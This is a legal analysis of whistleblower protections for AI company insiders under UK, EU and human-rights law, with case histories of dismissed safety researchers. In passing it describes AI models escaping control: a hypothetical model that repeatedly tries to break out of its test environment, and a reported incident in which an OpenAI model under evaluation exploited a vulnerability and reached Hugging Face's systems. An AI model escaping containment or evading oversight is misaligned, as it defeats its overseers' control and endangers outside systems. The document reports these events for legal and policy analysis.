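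The AI Security Institute describes itself as a research organisation within government and is not a regulator. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that it cannot compel companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill. That may be a reason to keep it off the list, since companies might share less with a body that also takes complaints from their staff. It is still odd that the officials best able to understand a report about a skipped biological weapons test count as "anyone else", so a researcher must meet the conditions of section 43G or 43H to tell them.

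Several bodies on the list have remits that come close:

- The Health and Safety Executive covers danger to the public from work activities, but only in industries where it enforces safety law. For offices that is usually the local council. A Google DeepMind researcher in King's Cross might therefore have to report a dangerous model to Camden Council.
- The Competition and Markets Authority covers sales of goods and services that harm consumers' interests. It would suit a case in which the company advertised a test that it never ran.
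- The business secretary covers company fraud and misconduct. The Order also gives the post consumer safety, which the plain-language list leaves out.
- The health secretary covers the protection of the public in England from disease and other dangers to health, which might extend to a model that helps people make pathogens.
- Ofcom covers services regulated under the Online Safety Act 2023, and the Information Commissioner covers data protection.

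A member of the House of Commons may be the best choice. MPs can receive a report on any matter in the Order, so the researcher does not have to decide whether a dangerous model is a matter for the council or the health secretary. The researcher can report to any MP, and one who sits on a science committee would be more likely to understand the report. An MP cannot require an inspection, but can question ministers and pass the evidence to the AI Security Institute.

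A worker who discloses to the wrong body may still be protected, because section 43F requires only a reasonable belief that the matter was within that body's remit. A tribunal will not accept, for example, that a researcher reasonably believed a model evaluation was within the water regulator's remit.

On 12 October 2026, ministers announced measures against AI risks, including work on how companies could report near misses. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) quotes the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, telling developers to "listen when your scientists warn of serious dangers". The measures would not in themselves give those scientists a prescribed person to report to. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Whistleblowing* (2026), a consultation on the whole whistleblowing framework, opened the same day and runs until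 8 January 2027.

### What section 43J leaves enforceable

Section 43J of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* voids any contract term that would prevent a worker from making a protected disclosure, even if the worker agreed to the term in a settlement that paid them to drop a legal claim, whatever the amount.

But whether a confidentiality clause is void depends on who receives the information. If the researcher meets the conditions of section 43F, the clause cannot stop them from telling an MP that nobody ran the test. It may be fully enforceable if they say the same thing in a newspaper interview, and they will not know for certain until a tribunal or court decides whether giving the interview was reasonable.

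Section 43J also gives little protection to opinions. "I no longer trust this company to test its models" contains hardly any information, so it is not a protected disclosure, and the section does not release a former employee from a promise not to say it. British law can therefore protect a damaging fact more than a mild criticism. For the same reason, section 43J has limited effect on the non-disparagement clause in Google DeepMind's London contracts, though a court might refuse to enforce that clause on other grounds. The section also leaves in place promises to keep technical secrets and not to reveal the size of a settlement.

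Section 43J may not cover a promise of silence in a share agreement. The section refers to agreements between a worker and "his employer", but staff of an American group often receive their shares under an agreement with the parent company. The parent could therefore argue that the section does not apply, though a tribunal might be reluctant to accept such an easy way round the Act.

Section 203 separately protects people who sign exit agreements in a hurry. A worker can settle a retaliation claim, but a privately negotiated settlement binds them only if it identifies the complaint and an independent adviser has explained its effect. The release OpenAI used in 2024, with seven days to sign and no requirement to take advice, would not have waived a British worker's whistleblowing claims.

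### Retaliation

Under section 47B of the Employment Rights Act 1996, an employer must not subject a worker to any detriment because of a protected disclosure. Dismissing an employee mainly for that reason is automatically unfair, however short their service, and there is no cap on compensation. An employee who applies within seven days of dismissal can ask the tribunal to order the employer to keep paying them until the hearing. The time limit for other claims has traditionally been three months. The Employment Rights Act 2025 provides for extending it to six, but it is safer to work to the shorter limit.

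Individual colleagues can be liable too. In *Timis v Osipov* (2018), the Court of Appeal upheld an award of about £1.7 million against two non-executive directors of an oil company who had brought about the dismissal of its chief executive for making protected disclosures.

The protection does not cover everything a worker does in connection with a disclosure. A teacher in *Bolton School v Evans* (2006) thought his school's new computer network was insecure, and broke into it to prove it. He lost his claim because the school had disciplined him for the break-in, not for reporting the weakness. An AI security researcher who tests a suspected flaw without permission is in the same position. An employer can also sometimes defeat a claim by showing that it acted because of how the worker made the disclosure, not because of the disclosure itself. In *Kong v Gulf International Bank* (2022), the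 bank successfully argued that it had dismissed an auditor for the way she criticised a colleague. Employers can abuse this distinction, since almost any serious warning implies that somebody has done a job badly.

British law may not apply to everyone who works for an international company. Littleton Chambers (2020), a set of barristers, discuss the "sufficient connection" test, which requires a person working abroad to show a strong enough link with Britain and its employment law. A researcher who works in London for an American company should have no difficulty, but one who works in San Francisco for Google DeepMind would probably struggle to show that British law applies.

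### People who have left

The Act protects former workers as well as current ones. Diana Woodward claimed that Abbey National, a bank she had left years earlier, was refusing her references because she had blown the whistle while working there. In *Woodward v Abbey National* (2006), the Court of Appeal held that section 47B covers harm that an employer inflicts after the job ends. A company that blocks a former researcher from selling shares because of a protected disclosure could face a similar claim.

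Woodward made her disclosures before leaving, but the EAT held in *Onyango v Berkeley* (2013) that a disclosure made after the job has ended can qualify too. UK law is much clearer on this point than California's, which does not plainly cover a report made after the last day.

A former employer may still defend itself in public. Edwin Jesudason, a surgeon, made serious allegations about Alder Hey, a children's hospital in Liverpool, and the hospital told others that the allegations were unfounded. The Court of Appeal accepted in 2020 that this could harm him, but found that the hospital had acted to limit damage to its reputation, not because he had made protected disclosures. An AI company that answers a critic with a hostile press statement could use the same argument.

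Workers who make a disclosure in one job are only partly protected against their next employer. In *BP v Elstone* (2010), the EAT decided that a worker can sue a new employer that punishes them for a disclosure made in an earlier job. But in *Sullivan v Isle of Wight Council* (2025), the Court of Appeal held that the Act does not generally protect job applicants. A researcher therefore has a claim if a rival developer hires them and then dismisses them over the old disclosure, but probably has none if the developer refuses to hire them because of it.

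### Non-executive directors and charity trustees

An executive director is usually an employee and has the same protection as other staff. A non-executive director is protected only if they count as a worker, which normally requires a contract to do work personally. Someone who receives a fee and has a detailed letter of appointment may meet that test. An unpaid charity trustee usually has no such contract.

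Human rights law may extend whistleblower protection to some people who are not legally workers. In *Gilham v Ministry of Justice* (2019), the Supreme Court extended it to a judge who had no contract, because excluding judges discriminated against them in their freedom of expression. Nigel MacLennan, who had become president-elect of the British Psychological Society, a charity, tried to extend that reasoning to trustees. He said the society had expelled him for raising concerns about how it was run. An employment tribunal ruled he was not a worker. In *MacLennan v British Psychological Society* (2024), the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that the tribunal had not properly considered the human rights argument and sent the case back. It thought a trustee's role could well resemble an occupation closely enough for the argument to succeed.

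No final ruling on that question appears to have been reported. The later case of *Sullivan* shows that the courts will not extend *Gilham* to everyone, though a trustee who runs an organisation has a better case than a person who has only applied to join one. A director in Helen Toner's position at a British AI nonprofit should not assume that Part IVA applies. In *Make Work Pay* (2026), the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade is also consulting on who counts as a worker.

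### The public-interest defence to breach of confidence

A director who falls outside Part IVA can still use the judge-made defence to claims for breach of confidence. Anyone can use it, including journalists. Workers may need it too, because section 43J voids only terms in agreements, and a duty of confidence can exist without an agreement. A successful defence defeats the company's claim but does not entitle anyone to compensation for losing a job.

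The public interest defence to breach of confidence began as a rule that nobody can be bound to keep a crime secret. *Initial Services v Putterill* (1967) widened it. A sales manager resigned from a laundry company, took documents with him and gave information to the Daily Mail. He said that the company had a secret price-fixing agreement with its competitors and had misled customers about the reason for a price rise. The Court of Appeal refused to strike out his defence. Lord Denning reasoned that the defence covered any misconduct that ought to be disclosed in the public interest, provided that the recipient had a proper interest in hearing about it. The proper recipient would often be the authorities, but could sometimes be the press.

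In *Lion Laboratories v Evans*, a 1984 case about breath-testing machines, the court held that disclosing a company's confidential information can be justified even if the company has done nothing wrong. The danger that innocent drivers would be convicted was enough. The same reasoning could cover disclosures about a dangerous AI model whose developer has behaved honestly.

*W v Egdell* (1989) is perhaps the case most like a safety warning. A psychiatrist examined a patient who had killed five people and concluded that he was still dangerous. When the patient's lawyers did not disclose the report, the psychiatrist sent it to the hospital, and a copy went to the Home Office. The Court of Appeal held that a real risk to the public justified the disclosure. The court would have taken a very different view if he had sold the story to a newspaper. A former director who sends the AI Security Institute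 a short account of a dangerous release could rely on this case, although the Institute is not a prescribed person.

In more recent cases, courts ask whether breaching the particular duty of confidence is in the public interest. This is harder to show than that the public would find the information interesting. In *ABC v Telegraph Media Group* (2018), a businessman, later named in Parliament as Philip Green, tried to stop a newspaper from reporting allegations of harassment made by employees who had signed settlement agreements. The Court of Appeal blocked publication until trial. It gave weight to the employees' independent legal advice, the substantial payments they had received, and the terms that let them report to the authorities. Green dropped the case the next year. An exit agreement should carry much less weight if the leaver signed it within seven days, without legal advice or additional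 payment.

Under the Human Rights Act 1998, a company that wants a court to block publication before trial must normally show that it would probably win at trial. In *Cream Holdings v Banerjee* (2004), an accountant dismissed by a nightclub group had given a Liverpool newspaper documents about alleged corruption. The House of Lords lifted the order against publication because the group had not met that standard. Meta got its order against Sarah Wynn-Williams from an arbitrator, and might have found an English court harder to persuade, at least if her allegations were of real public concern.

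### What the Employment Rights Act 2025 changes

The new limit on non-disclosure agreements in the Employment Rights Act 2025 concerns harassment and discrimination, not safety. Crossland Solicitors' *Employment Rights Act 2025* explains that the Act inserts section 202A into the 1996 Act. This section will void any agreement that prevents a worker from making allegations or disclosures about harassment or discrimination, or about how the employer responded. Unlike section 43J, it does not require the worker to satisfy the tests in Part IVA.

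The section is not yet in force. The government consulted until July 2026 on which agreements to exempt, and Crossland Solicitors expect the change to take effect in 2027. It will not apply to agreements already signed, so Wynn-Williams has been asking for a retrospective ban.

Suppose a researcher leaves in 2028 after complaining about sexual harassment by a manager and about a safety test the manager cancelled. Unless an exemption applied, the exit agreement could not stop the researcher from telling a newspaper about the harassment. Section 43J would still govern disclosures about the cancelled test, and the researcher would have to satisfy section 43G or 43H before telling the newspaper about it.

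## Which disclosures does EU law protect?

Since 2 August 2026, EU law has explicitly protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The protection comes from *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive. It covers former staff and outside directors, and lets them report straight to an authority and, under certain conditions, go to the press. Its main limit is that the report must concern a breach of particular EU laws.

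### How the AI Act uses the Directive

Under the European Union's *Article 87*, the Whistleblower Directive "shall apply to the reporting of infringements of this Regulation", meaning the AI Act. The article took effect with much of the Act on 2 August 2026. Before then, the European Commission warned that people who broke a non-disclosure agreement to report a breach of the Act had no legal protection against retaliation, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025).

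*EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), a commentary by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), took a more generous view, arguing that the AI Act is a product safety law and that the Directive already covered product safety. Anyone who made a report before August 2026 may still need that argument. But the Directive lists the laws it covers in an annex, and the Council of the European Union described that list as exhaustive.

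The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, amended the AI Act but did not change Article 87. It postponed the main duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to December 2027 or August 2028. Until then, a company that ignores those duties is usually not breaking the Act, so its staff have no breach to report. The Omnibus did not postpone the duties on companies that develop general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

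A directive binds governments, which must write it into national law, so a researcher in Dublin would sue under an Irish statute. When the EU passed its Digital Markets Act in 2022, it amended the Directive to include that law. The AI Act is not in the Directive's list of amendments up to December 2024, so a national statute that copied the annex may not mention it. The researcher could answer that Article 87 of the AI Act applies in every member state without national legislation, because it is part of a regulation. No court appears to have decided the point. In a guide for AI insiders, Koivula and Koch warn that some countries may be slow to update their laws.

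### What counts as a breach

Koivula and Koch give the example of an employee who reports that a model has inadequate cybersecurity. Article 55 of the AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones, whose failures could cause harm across the EU. An engineer could therefore report that managers have refused for six months to fix a flaw that would let an intruder copy the model's weights. Article 55 also requires developers to evaluate these models and reduce the risks, so a report that nobody ran a biological weapons test could be protected too, although the company might argue that its other tests were enough.

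Under the Directive, a breach includes conduct that would "defeat the object or the purpose" of the rules. An employee could therefore report a company for using a test so easy that no model could fail it, even if the test technically counts as an evaluation. Employees can also report attempts to conceal a breach, and breaches that are very likely but have not happened yet. For example, a researcher who learns that the company will release an untested model can report this before the release.

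The AI Act regulates more conduct than American law does, so fewer disclosures about dangers lose protection for failing to show a breach. Releasing LawAI's hypothetical model, which helps people make biological weapons, may be legal in the United States, but in the EU it could breach the duty to reduce systemic risks.

Dangers that arise before release are more likely to fall outside the Directive. Article 2(8) of the European Union's AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market or into service. If an unreleased model keeps trying to break out of its test environment and the company carries on testing without improving the containment, that may be very dangerous, but it probably does not breach the AI Act.

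The exemption does not extend to "testing in real world conditions", a phrase open to dispute. Sayidali and colleagues recount that in 2026 an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, broke out and reached Hugging Face's systems. An employee who had foreseen the risk could argue that a test with a route to the internet takes place in the real world. The company would reply that the phrase refers to planned trials outside the laboratory, which seems the better reading. The employee might do better to look for a breach of EU network security rules, which the Directive covers separately.

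Koivula and Koch also think it is unclear whether the Directive covers risks from a model that a company uses only internally. This uncertainty could matter a great deal, because a developer's most capable model may be available only to its own staff.

### Former staff, contractors and outside directors

Article 4 of the Directive covers employees, self-employed contractors, shareholders, volunteers, trainees and the staff of suppliers. It also covers members of a company's management or supervisory body, "including non-executive members". They remain protected after they leave if they learned of the breach through their work. A director in Helen Toner's position would have the same rights as an employee under the Directive, but has little protection under American whistleblower statutes and an uncertain claim under British ones.

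The Directive also prohibits retaliation against people who help someone make a report, and against colleagues or relatives who could suffer for it at work. If a researcher reports OpenAI, for example, the company may not punish a spouse who also works there. Helpers must be individuals, so an organisation that advises the researcher does not qualify as one.

Under Article 6, the person needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and falls within the Directive, whatever their motive for reporting it. As in the UK, a reasonable mistake does not remove the protection. Unsubstantiated rumours are not enough, and member states must provide penalties for anyone who knowingly reports false information.

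### Reporting to the company or an authority

Companies with 50 or more workers must run an internal reporting channel, acknowledge each report within seven days and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgement. The Directive allows them to open the channel to former workers but does not require it. Governments should encourage staff to report internally first where that would work and carries no risk of retaliation, but anyone may go directly to a competent national authority.

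Former directors and employees may also report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Under Article 6(4), people who report to a relevant EU body qualify for protection on the same terms as those who report to a national authority.

The AI Office has had its own reporting channel since November 2025. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the channel accepts reports from people with a professional connection to a developer of general-purpose models, or of other AI systems that the office supervises. They can write in any official EU language, attach documents and remain anonymous. Officials can ask questions and send updates through a secure inbox without learning who the person is.

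According to Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the office confirms receipt within seven working days and states within 14 whether it can handle the case. Within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances, it gives feedback on what it has done. AIWI adds that three designated staff members receive all the reports and need the whistleblower's consent before they share identifying details with third parties. AIWI advised the office on these policies, so it is not wholly independent, and it acknowledges that it cannot verify how they work in practice.

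The AI Office accepts a wider range of reports than the Directive protects. The Commission, as quoted by AIWI, says the Office welcomes information about breaches of the AI Act and also about activities that "could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". The Office could therefore take seriously a report about the unreleased model that keeps trying to break out. But if the company identified and punished the person who made the report, that person would have a claim only if they had reasonable grounds to think the Directive covered it.

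Anonymity also has practical limits. If only four people knew that a test never ran, the company can make a good guess at who reported it, though an anonymous reporter whom it identifies can still claim protection. People who want to stay anonymous also need to use the right form, because the European Commission's similarly named *AI Act Complaints Tool* requires a name and contact details.

The AI Office can now act on the reports it receives. It gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). But its evaluation unit had only 36 staff just before those powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A team that small can do much more with a specific report than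 with a general warning about a company's culture.

### When a person may go public

Article 15 of the Directive protects public disclosures made in either of two ways. One is to report to an authority first, with or without an internal report, and go public if nobody takes appropriate action in time. Suppose a researcher reports a skipped test to the AI Office in September. The researcher can probably speak to a newspaper if the office has done nothing by the following January, but probably not if it has opened an investigation, because even a slow investigation is likely to count as appropriate action.

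The other way allows someone to go public immediately if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may pose "an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", such as a risk of irreversible damage. A company's plan to publish the weights of a dangerous model next week is perhaps the clearest AI example, since nobody can recall the weights afterwards. The British rule on exceptionally serious failures is stricter, because the failure must actually be that serious.

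A person may also go public immediately if, because of the particular circumstances, reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or have little prospect of success. The Directive gives the examples of a case where someone may destroy evidence and one where the authority is colluding with the company. The AI Office's small staff would probably not count as a particular circumstance, because it affects every case.

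The Directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, treat giving information to civil society organisations as a form of public disclosure. A researcher who gives information to a nonprofit evaluator such as METR may therefore have to meet the same conditions as one who gives it to a newspaper, even if METR keeps it secret. Countries with constitutional protection for press sources, such as Sweden, may allow more disclosures.

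### Immunity, burden of proof and waivers

Article 21 gives people who meet these conditions immunity as well as protection from retaliation. They do not breach any restriction on disclosure and are not liable for the disclosure, provided they had reasonable grounds to believe it was necessary to reveal the breach. The immunity covers claims for defamation, breach of secrecy, breach of copyright and disclosure of trade secrets, whereas Section 1833 in the United States covers only trade secret claims. People who expose misconduct that breaks no law can still rely on the separate exception in Article 5(b) of the Trade Secrets Directive.

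The word "necessary" limits what a person may include. A researcher revealing that nobody ran the biological weapons test may need to name the test and give the release date, but does not need to publish the test's prompts and could be liable for doing so.

The same article covers how the person obtained the information. Someone who copied an email without permission is not liable for doing so unless the copying was itself a criminal offence. Breaking into a manager's account would be a crime under most national laws.

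A person who claims retaliation has to prove only that they made the report and suffered harm. The court must then presume that the company acted because of the report, unless the company proves that it had properly justified reasons. In California, an employee must first show that the report contributed to the dismissal. The Directive's examples of retaliation include bad references, blacklisting and financial loss, so they would probably cover a developer's refusal to let a former employee sell shares.

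Under Article 24, no agreement, including an arbitration clause signed before the dispute, can waive or limit these rights. A company in the EU therefore could not use a clause like the one Meta invoked against Sarah Wynn-Williams to keep a protected person's retaliation claim out of court. But the article protects only rights under the Directive, so a promise not to call the company reckless may remain enforceable, as it may under section 43J in the UK.

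### Privilege, national security and national differences

The Directive does not override legal or medical privilege, the protection of classified information, the secrecy of judges' deliberations or rules on criminal procedure. A researcher could therefore report a skipped test but not the lawyers' memo about it. National rules on privilege differ, especially for in-house lawyers, so the same memo might have more protection in one country than another.

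Member states also keep their powers over national security. The Directive does not apply to reports about defence or security procurement unless specific EU laws cover them. A researcher who works on classified evaluations for a defence ministry should assume that the ordinary channels are unavailable for that work.

All member states had adopted national laws by July 2025, according to Koivula and Koch. But a 2024 Commission report found that several of these laws had shortcomings in which breaches they covered and how they protected people against retaliation. Some authorities refuse anonymous reports, and some countries allow public disclosure only as a last resort. Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, had not named an authority to receive reports about AI when Koivula and Koch wrote their guide. Member states may give people more protection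 than the Directive requires.

### Does the Directive protect someone in San Francisco?

Suppose a former OpenAI researcher who always worked in San Francisco reports a breach to the AI Office. If OpenAI offers its models in the EU, the AI Act applies to them and the office can investigate. AIWI confirms that people outside the EU may use the office's reporting channel, but it concludes that a California-based employee gets no EU protection against retaliation.

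The Directive has no rule about where a person must work. Koivula and Koch ask whether EU law governs the working relationship, and they apply this test generously to people who work in Europe under foreign contracts. Their approach fits the EU's rules on cross-border employment, under which employees generally keep the basic protections of the country where they usually work, whatever law their contract names.

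| Place of work | Law named in the contract | Does the Directive's protection apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Dublin | Irish | Yes, through Irish law |
| Paris | Californian | Yes, according to Koivula and Koch |
| San Francisco | Irish | Yes, according to Koivula and Koch |
| San Francisco | Californian | No |
| London | English | No; the UK's own law applies |

A researcher in the fourth row could not realistically use Article 21 against OpenAI. If the company sued in California for breach of a confidentiality agreement, the court would apply American law, and the immunity in a European directive would not bind it. The company could also refuse to let the researcher sell shares, and the AI Office would have no power to reverse that decision.

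American law adds little protection. The trade secret immunity does not cover disclosures to the AI Office, and California's section 1102.5 protects reports of violations of local, state or federal law, but not of the AI Act. AIWI suggests that a researcher might qualify for SEC whistleblower protection if the information shows that the company materially misled its shareholders, but the researcher would have to report separately to the SEC.

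The researcher's main protection is therefore the AI Office's confidentiality. It would be safer to leave trade secrets out of the European report and, if the facts also suggest a breach of American law, to report them to an American authority first. A skipped test may well breach SB 53 as well as the AI Act, and California's attorney general would then be an obvious authority to tell. However, American protection for people who report after leaving is also uncertain.

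### The human rights test for leaks

People in Europe whose disclosures fall outside the Directive can still rely on Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression. The European Court of Human Rights, which interprets the convention, is part of the Council of Europe, a 46-country organisation separate from the EU. The court's case law also binds the United Kingdom, and British courts must take its decisions into account under the Human Rights Act 1998. Its leading case on whistleblowers is *Halet v. Luxembourg* (European Court of Human Rights, 2023).

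The test began with *Guja v. Moldova* (2008). Iacob Guja, who ran the press department of the prosecutor general's office, gave a newspaper two letters that suggested politicians were pressuring prosecutors. He lost his job, and the court held that Moldova had violated his freedom of expression. Yurttaguel (2024) sets out the six criteria the court used to weigh the public's interest in the information against an employee's duty of loyalty.

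In *Heinisch v. Germany* (2011), the Strasbourg court applied them to a warning about safety. Brigitte Heinisch, a nurse at a care home in Berlin, repeatedly told managers that staff shortages were putting residents at risk. She then filed a criminal complaint against the company, and the company dismissed her. Prosecutors dropped the case, but the court held that someone who complains in good faith cannot be expected to predict the outcome of an investigation. Under the *Heinisch* criteria, employees may even disclose secret information if the public interest is strong, according to *ECtHR*, a report in the European criminal law journal eucrim.

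Raphaël Halet was one of two employees of the accounting firm PwC who gave journalists hundreds of documents about favourable tax deals in Luxembourg, according to ETUC's *Halet v Luxembourg (no. 21884/18)*. PwC dismissed him in December 2014. A district court sentenced him to nine months in prison and a €1,000 fine, and an appeal court removed the prison sentence but kept the fine, according to Jean-Monnet-Saar, a European law website. According to the legal charity Media Defence, the Luxembourg judges thought that his documents contained nothing "essential, new and unknown", and a smaller panel of the European Court of Human Rights accepted that test in 2021.

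In February 2023 the Grand Chamber, the largest panel of the European Court of Human Rights, reversed that decision by twelve votes to five. It held in *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023) that the national judges had taken too narrow a view of the public interest, because information can contribute to a debate that has already started. The national judges had also considered only the harm to PwC, while the Grand Chamber also weighed the theft of data, the breach of professional secrecy and the harm to PwC's clients, and still found that the public interest was greater. Voorhoof's commentary (2023) notes that the court accepted protecting PwC's reputation as a legitimate aim, but not that a criminal penalty was necessary to achieve it.

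Suppose a former researcher at a European office tells a newspaper that the company released a model without the biological weapons test it had promised, and hands over one internal email as evidence.

| *Guja* criterion | What would help the researcher | What would hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting channel | The company and an authority ignored earlier reports | The researcher never tried an authority that could have acted |
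| Public interest | Many people use the model and could be at risk | The account mostly concerns office politics |
| Authenticity | The email is genuine and the researcher checked whether another team ran the test | The researcher relied on a rumour |
| Good faith | The researcher wanted to prevent harm | The researcher sold the story |
| Harm caused | The account leaves out technical details and uninvolved colleagues | It includes prompts that help people attack the model |
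| Severity of the penalty | The researcher faces a conviction or a ruinous damages claim | The only consequence is a mild reprimand |

The outcome depends on several criteria taken together. The researcher's position looks fairly strong if they first wrote to the AI Office and received no useful answer. It would be much weaker if they gave the newspaper the whole test plan, because after *Halet* a court should consider harm to other people as well as to the company.

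*Halet* is especially useful for disclosures about dangerous but lawful conduct. The tax deals were legal, but the Grand Chamber accepted that the public can have an interest in lawful conduct that is reprehensible. It also accepted that internal reporting may be pointless when the conduct is part of the employer's normal business, and that an employee may then go directly to the press. A researcher could make the same argument about a company that openly accepts a high risk of catastrophe in order to compete.

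Article 10 binds governments, so the researcher could not sue the company in Strasbourg. They would first have to defend themselves in the national courts and then argue that those courts failed to protect their freedom of expression. Halet won more than eight years after PwC dismissed him. The criteria are more useful earlier, when a national judge decides whether to punish a leak or enforce a promise of silence.

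A former outside director may get less protection. As legalblog.ie's *Whistleblowing [ECHR]* explains, the court gives whistleblowers special protection partly because they owe loyalty to their employer and partly because they depend on their employer for a living. A director owes the company at least as much loyalty as an employee does, but a director with another career may depend on it very little. Article 10 would still protect the director's freedom of expression, though a court might give more weight to the duty of confidentiality.

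## What happened to AI insiders who spoke?

Hardly any AI insiders have tested these laws in court. The consequences of speaking depended mostly on whom insiders told and whether they still worked for the company. Those who lost their jobs had raised concerns internally or talked to outside researchers. People who resigned and then criticised a developer's approach to safety have mostly faced no reported legal action. The harshest response to a public critic was Meta's case against Sarah Wynn-Williams, over a memoir that had little to do with AI safety. Some of the most specific evidence of governance failures came from witnesses under oath.

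| Audience | Speaker | What the speaker revealed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board | Leopold Aschenbrenner, OpenAI, 2024 | A memo about weak security | By his account, an official warning; later, dismissal over an alleged leak |
| Outside safety groups | Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, OpenAI, 2026 | Disputed, and still unpublished | Dismissal |
| A newspaper | Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, 2024 | A product test that bypassed a safety review | Microsoft denied it, then confirmed it |
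| The public | Jacob Coxon, formerly of Anthropic, 2026 | Opinions and forecasts | No reported legal action |
| A court | Mira Murati, formerly of OpenAI, 2026 | An allegedly false statement about a safety review | The case ended on other grounds |
| Legislators | William Saunders, formerly of OpenAI, 2024 | Past security weaknesses | No reported legal action |

### Warnings inside the company

Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems far more capable than people. He wrote a memo warning that spies could steal model weights and, after a major security incident, shared it with the board. He says human resources then gave him an official warning for sharing it, as the blogger thezvi recounts in *OpenAI #8*. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking confidential information, according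 to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner says the alleged leak was a planning document he had sent to three outside researchers for comment, with the sensitive parts removed. OpenAI said it did not dismiss him over his security concerns.

Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a company rule and also give warnings the company dislikes. California's section 1102.5 might not have helped him, because weak security is not necessarily illegal.

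In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, the safety executive who led its product policy team. The Wall Street Journal reported that she had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. She had told colleagues that the company could not reliably keep erotic content away from teenagers and that its safeguards against child exploitation material were inadequate. OpenAI accused her of sex discrimination against a male colleague and said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. She called the accusation "absolutely false". Nobody has published evidence that settles which account is right. If she sued, her warning about child exploitation material would probably help her most, because it is easier to connect to a specific law than a general objection to erotica.

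Internal warnings can also fail. Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) attributes this account to a letter by members of Congress, which cites the New York Times.

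### Three researchers and an outside evaluator

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI invited two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine its internal records. METR published a detailed report in late August 2026. About a month later, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni have all described their work and what the company told them, in posts on X and in a joint letter titled *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

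| Person | Role | Reason OpenAI gave, by their account | Their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR during the investigation | The way he communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing | "Talking to METR was my job" |
| Balesni | Worked on the investigation and on safety commitments between companies | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, with a hint that he had leaked intellectual property | He never shared company intellectual property, and removed sensitive details from what he sent |
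| Wang | Co-led work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe | She accessed an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it |

Wang's case differs from the others because it does not obviously involve an outside group. According to the researchers, the executive's messages appeared in Wang's inbox with nothing to distinguish them from her own. She accidentally opened a sensitive one and told the executive within minutes.

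Balesni was trying to get AI companies to agree to keep their models monitorable, meaning that people can follow a model's reasoning by reading what it writes as it works. The researchers say that board members and senior executives knew about this work and that he kept his managers informed. They also deny leaking a story about the monitorability of OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, a technology publication, and say the story damaged their own efforts.

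OpenAI has given only general reasons for the dismissals. On 1 October it said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". In a later statement to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), it said that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. It told NPR, in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), that each had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling "went beyond" their work with an outside evaluation group, so some of it may have concerned that work. METR declined to comment.

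The researchers addressed their letter to three bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI and made it public on 8 October. They complained that the company had dismissed them for conduct that had been normal a month earlier, so colleagues could no longer tell what the rules were. They did not accuse it of breaking any law. They asked OpenAI to keep its September promise of ongoing access for independent evaluators, avoid developments that make models harder to monitor, and set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

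OpenAI responded publicly the next day. It said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had disclosed, and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026). It was finalising contracts with outside assessors. In an internal memo that OpenAI gave to NPR, a research leader "strongly" agreed with the three researchers' recommendations. OpenAI can also point out that 394 of its employees signed a petition in favour of slowing frontier development, which suggests that it does not punish everyone who speaks up.

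A more specific allegation came out later in October. OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at Redwood. A company investigating a security incident has good reason to want complete records, particularly when regulators may ask for them. But using disappearing messages does not show that anyone shared a secret. If the messages are gone, both OpenAI and the researchers may struggle to prove what the researchers did or did not send.

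Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman on 29 October. They asked him to explain by 13 November what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. Constantin reports that they also asked him to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. No public answer has been reported, and no lawsuit by the researchers or by OpenAI has been reported either. The dismissals and Korbak's official role with METR are established, but it has not been established what the three shared or whether it broke a clear rule.

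### Does authorised work with an evaluator count as whistleblowing?

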